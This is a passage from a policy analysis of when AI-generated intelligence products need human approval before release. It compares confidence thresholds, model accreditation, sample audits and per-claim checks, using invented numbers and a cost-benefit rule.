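Ehstand acknowledges that an office may draw the line between routine and serious content in the wrong place. This is a bigger problem in intelligence than in purchasing, because the sender often can't foresee how readers will use a report. An analyst might send a ship's cargo list to help colleagues study trade routes, and a commander might use it a month later to justify a boarding.

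One remedy is to base the need for a check on how a report will be used as well as on the report itself. An agency could let readers use an unapproved report for background but require them to request a check before acting on it. This rule would have made the late check in the ship case routine, though it would depend on commanders following it under pressure and on someone being available to open the manifest.

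British policy also lets the amount of human involvement vary. A 2024 defense ministry directive, which Ehstand quotes, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in military AI. That wording allows sensible judgments about each product, but it also allows an office to decide that very little checking is appropriate in its context.

### Approval below a confidence threshold

An office could also use the model's confidence score to decide which products need approval, sending a product automatically if it scored at least 0.95 and passing anything lower to a person. No intelligence agency appears to have published such a rule, but companies often use one for software that reads forms or screens online posts.

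Reviewing only the lowest-scoring products can save a great deal of work. Suppose the office with 1,000 products and 30 errors a day reviews the 200 products with the lowest scores, and those contain 18 of the errors. At six minutes each, the reviews take 20 hours instead of 100. Reviewers who catch 60 percent of the errors they see would stop about 11 errors, compared with 18 if they reviewed everything.

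These savings require scores that separate likely errors from unlikely ones. Choosing a safe threshold also requires calibrated scores, which match how often the model is right. Testers measure calibration by grouping detections with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share that people confirm.

Even perfectly calibrated scores let some errors through. Of 100,000 detections with a score of 0.97, about 3,000 will be wrong, and a threshold of 0.95 would let all of these errors pass without review. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would send them to a reviewer, along with the roughly 97,000 correct detections.

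A model can also be as accurate on average as its scores imply but unreliable in particular conditions. The following invented results are for 1,000 detections that all scored 0.97.

| Background | Detections | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare ground | 900 | 895 | 5 |
| Snow | 100 | 75 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 970 | 30 |

On snow, one in four detections is wrong, but the detector looks perfectly calibrated because 97 percent of all detections are correct. After a week of heavy snowfall, the office would send out many more wrong reports with the same high scores.

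Testers can reduce this problem by measuring calibration separately for snow, unfamiliar sensors and other difficult conditions. The office could also require approval whenever an image differs a lot from those used in testing, whatever its score.

An enemy who wants to cause confident errors is harder to deal with. A good decoy has the features the detector learned to associate with a real launcher, so it may score higher than a real launcher under a net. Whitworth told the Defense Writers Group that "very clever adversaries" would try to confound both the training data and the models. He trusted analysts with decades of experience to notice this quickly, but a threshold would keep the most convincing decoys from reaching them.

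Scores for individual objects also don't account for objects the software misses. If it finds eight fighters and overlooks three, all eight may have high scores even though the count is wrong. The office would need a score for the whole count, and testers would have to check such scores against images in which people had counted every aircraft.

Confidence thresholds are also harder to apply to language models, because a model's certainty about its next word differs from the chance that a claim is true. A developer can ask the model to state its confidence, but the model generates that number in much the same way as the rest of the report. A threshold seems best suited to routine detections, where testers can collect thousands of answers and an occasional confident error does little harm.

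### Accrediting the model and auditing samples

An agency can approve the software that makes its products instead of approving each product. NGA's Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models program, which began as a trial in 2024, evaluates how developers build and test a model. In its announcement of the program, NGA (2024) did not give a maximum error rate or describe any later audits of the model's products.

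Whitworth compared a model to an entry-level analyst whom people continually teach. He expected models to qualify at one level of maturity before attempting the next, through several levels, and he wanted the process to be "swift and repeatable." The first two models to pass were one used in NGA Maven and one from a partner agency.

NGA expanded the effort in 2026 by inviting companies to submit computer-vision models to a 90-day accreditation campaign. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* reports that officials treat accredited models as vetted for operational use, which could help their makers win contracts. The campaign was due to run through July 21, according to SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026).

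The attraction of reviewing systems instead of individual products is that there are far fewer systems. The Pentagon had counted 378 uses of AI across the department as of February 2026, according to an October report by the GAO. Some of those uses probably involve several models, but specialists could still examine a few hundred systems in depth, which they could never do for millions of detections.

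However, accreditation doesn't establish that a product can skip human approval. When a reporter asked about responsible use in 2024, Whitworth said that the program was "not addressing autonomy necessarily" but "just the quality of the model." A mediocre model may be adequate for counting parked trucks, but even a good one may be too unreliable for a report that could start a conflict with China.

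Auditing samples can show whether a model still performs as well as it did in testing. Suppose the office sends its 1,000 products a day automatically and analysts spend five hours a day auditing 50 chosen at random. If 3 percent of products are wrong, the sample will contain about 1.5 errors a day, and analysts who catch 60 percent of errors will find about one. After 20 days they will have audited 1,000 products and found errors in about 18, or 1.8 percent. Because analysts miss some errors, the office has to divide this figure by the catch rate to estimate the actual error rate, which is 3 percent.

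If snow raises the error rate to 10 percent, the analysts will find about three errors a day instead of one. Three errors in one day could be chance, so managers might wait several days before they suspect the model. Meanwhile, the office will send out about 100 wrong products a day. Auditing more products during the first snowfall would shorten the delay.

Sampling does very little for the reader of any one report, since 95 percent of the products are never audited. This may not matter for routine counts, because the office mainly needs to know that they are usually right. But high average accuracy offers little reassurance about a single report that could cause a disaster. Agencies could reasonably combine accreditation and audits for routine work while keeping prior approval for a short list of dangerous products.

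### Recording a check of each claim

Ehstand's other option is to require the record described earlier for AI-assisted documents above a set value or level of risk. An intelligence agency could be stricter and release a report only after someone has compared each claim with its source and recorded the result.

This standard requires the kind of check readers might assume a signature represents, but it is slow to apply. If each claim takes two minutes to check, a report with 20 claims takes 40 minutes, and 1,000 such reports a day would take 667 hours. Reviewers under that pressure would probably start marking claims as checked without properly checking them.

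An office could require the recorded check for only the three claims that matter most in each report, which would bring the time back to six minutes. Software could open each source at the relevant passage, though a person would still have to read it. An error in the other 17 claims could go unnoticed, but readers would know which three a person had checked.

Some claims also have no source passage to compare them with. "No launchers are in the valley" depends on a whole set of images, and the record could list which ones a person searched. "The brigade is preparing to move" depends on an analyst's reasoning. The record could list the evidence and name the analyst, but a reviewer would still have to judge whether the reasoning was sound.

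A shared record might help allies decide how far to trust each other's reports. In May 2026, a NATO official said the alliance needed policies for sharing AI-generated intelligence. The official also said NATO's 32 members were sharing commercial data through exceptions and workarounds (Wentling, 2026, *Policies needed to share AI-generated intel across NATO countries, official says*). Ehstand warns that agreeing on a common format across different legal systems could take years. The United States could start sooner by attaching its own record to the reports it shares.

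### How the standards would have handled the wartime cases

The ship and school cases are a useful test, because several standards would have missed at least one of them.

| Standard | False cargo report | Outdated record of the Minab site |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every product | Approval required | Approval required only if a target record counts as a product |
| Approve by subject | Possibly exempt until someone proposed a boarding | Approval required, because it concerned targeting |
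| Approve by consequence | Approval required if the sender foresaw a boarding | Approval required before the strike |
| Approve below a confidence threshold | Exempt if the chatbot gave a high score or none | Exempt, because a human record has no score |
| Accredit the model and audit samples | Checked only if it fell in the sample | Not covered if audits include only AI products |
| Record a check of each claim | Comparison with the manifest required | Caught only if the check covered the date of the evidence |

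Requiring approval would not have guaranteed that anyone found the error, as the repeated reviews of the building in Minab showed.

The two standards that depend on a model's score or accreditation do worst here. They could still work well for some machine-generated products, but an agency that relied on them alone would have no check on errors that people introduced.

### Weighing a likely error against the cost of review

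A simple calculation can help an office decide when prior approval is worthwhile. It uses the error rate *e*, the catch rate *c* and three costs. *L* is the average loss when a wrong product reaches its readers, allowing for the chance that nobody acts on it. *R* is the cost of reviewing one product, and *D* is the average cost of making its readers wait. All three must be in the same units, such as dollars or an agency's own points.

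If the office sends a product without review, its expected loss is *e* × *L*. If a reviewer checks it first, some errors still get through, and the office also pays for the review and the delay. The total is then *e* × (1 − *c*) × *L* + *R* + *D*. Reviewing first is better when this total is smaller than *e* × *L*, which simplifies to

*e* × *c* × *L* > *R* + *D*

The left side is the average loss that a review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs. In each of three invented cases, 3 percent of products are wrong and reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors, so *e* × *c* is 0.018.

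| Product | *L* | Loss prevented (*e* × *c* × *L*) | Cost (*R* + *D*) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine aircraft count | 500 | 9 | 20 | Send it and audit a sample |
| Report that could prompt a boarding | 1,000,000 | 18,000 | 1,000 | Approve it first |
| Missile warning | 1,000,000 | 18,000 | More than 50,000, mostly delay | Send it at once and check in parallel |

Approving every routine count before release would cost more than twice as much as the errors it prevented. Auditing one count in 20 after release would cost at most 1 per count and cause no delay. Prior approval would be worth its cost once the loss from an error exceeded about 1,100, as it would if the same count went to people choosing targets.

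The boarding report is a much clearer case. Approval would be worthwhile if a shared error cost more than about 56,000, so the estimate of 1,000,000 could be 18 times too high without changing the decision. A poor review would lose most of this benefit. With the 3 percent catch rate from the pessimistic 20-second example, approval would prevent an average loss of only 900.

Better software could eventually make even this approval unnecessary. If the catch rate stayed at 60 percent, the error rate would have to fall below about one in 600. An agency that checked 1,800 comparable reports and found no errors could be about 95 percent confident that the rate was below that level, provided that its testers had missed nothing. But few offices write that many reports that could lead to the boarding of a foreign ship.

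*D* is so high for the missile warning because people may die if they learn of a real attack too late. Reviewing the warning before release would prevent an average loss of 18,000 but cost more than 50,000. If an analyst checks the warning after it goes out, nobody has to wait. If a correction would arrive in time to avoid a tenth of the loss from a false warning, this later check would save 1,800 on average and be worthwhile if it cost less than that.

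This approach combines approval by consequence with what testing and audits can reveal about a model. It also gives a subject rule a limited use, since an office could set one value of *L* for runway obstacles and another for old piers. A confidence score can supply a separate *e* for each product if testers have calibrated the score for the conditions. An office could do the arithmetic once for each type of product and use, rather than for every report, and repeat it when the software or the readers changed.

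### What the calculation leaves out

Reviewers also block correct products by mistake. If *b* is the share of correct products they block and *V* is the average loss from blocking one, the right side of the rule needs another term, (1 − *e*) × *b* × *V*. For the missile warning, suppose reviewers would block 2 percent of correct warnings and blocking one would cause an average loss of 1,000,000. The average loss from these mistakes would be 19,400, which is more than the 18,000 that review would prevent, even if review took no time. For such warnings, an agency might let a reviewer add doubts to the message but not stop it.

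The rule also treats errors in different products as independent. One software update could cause the same error in 200 aircraft counts, and a commander who saw the counts agree might trust them all more. The total loss could then be far more than 200 times the loss from one wrong count.

A reviewer who spotted a repeated error early could stop the remaining products, so checking the first products after every update would be much more useful than the rule implies. But if the reviewer couldn't see the error either, checking all 200 would not help.

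The calculation counts only the errors that human approval prevents and leaves out responsibility. A commander, or the family of someone killed by mistake, might want an explanation from a person who had examined the evidence. An agency could name the official who decided that a type of product didn't need approval, and record the figures behind the decision. That official could defend the policy but could not explain why the software reached a particular result, such as a count of eleven fighters.

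*L* is the hardest number to estimate. If a mistaken boarding had one chance in 1,000 of starting a conflict that cost 10 billion, that risk alone would add 10 million to *L*, ten times the value used above. Nobody can measure the probability or the cost of such a conflict, and many people would object to putting deaths on the same scale as an analyst's wages.

An agency can sometimes avoid the problem by asking only whether *L* is above the break-even point. Almost anyone would agree that mistakenly boarding a Chinese ship does more than 56 times as much harm as the hour or so of checking and delay assumed in the example. The answer is less obvious for a report that changes one sentence in a president's briefing. An office that wanted to skip reviews could choose a low figure for *L*, so somebody outside the office would need to set it.
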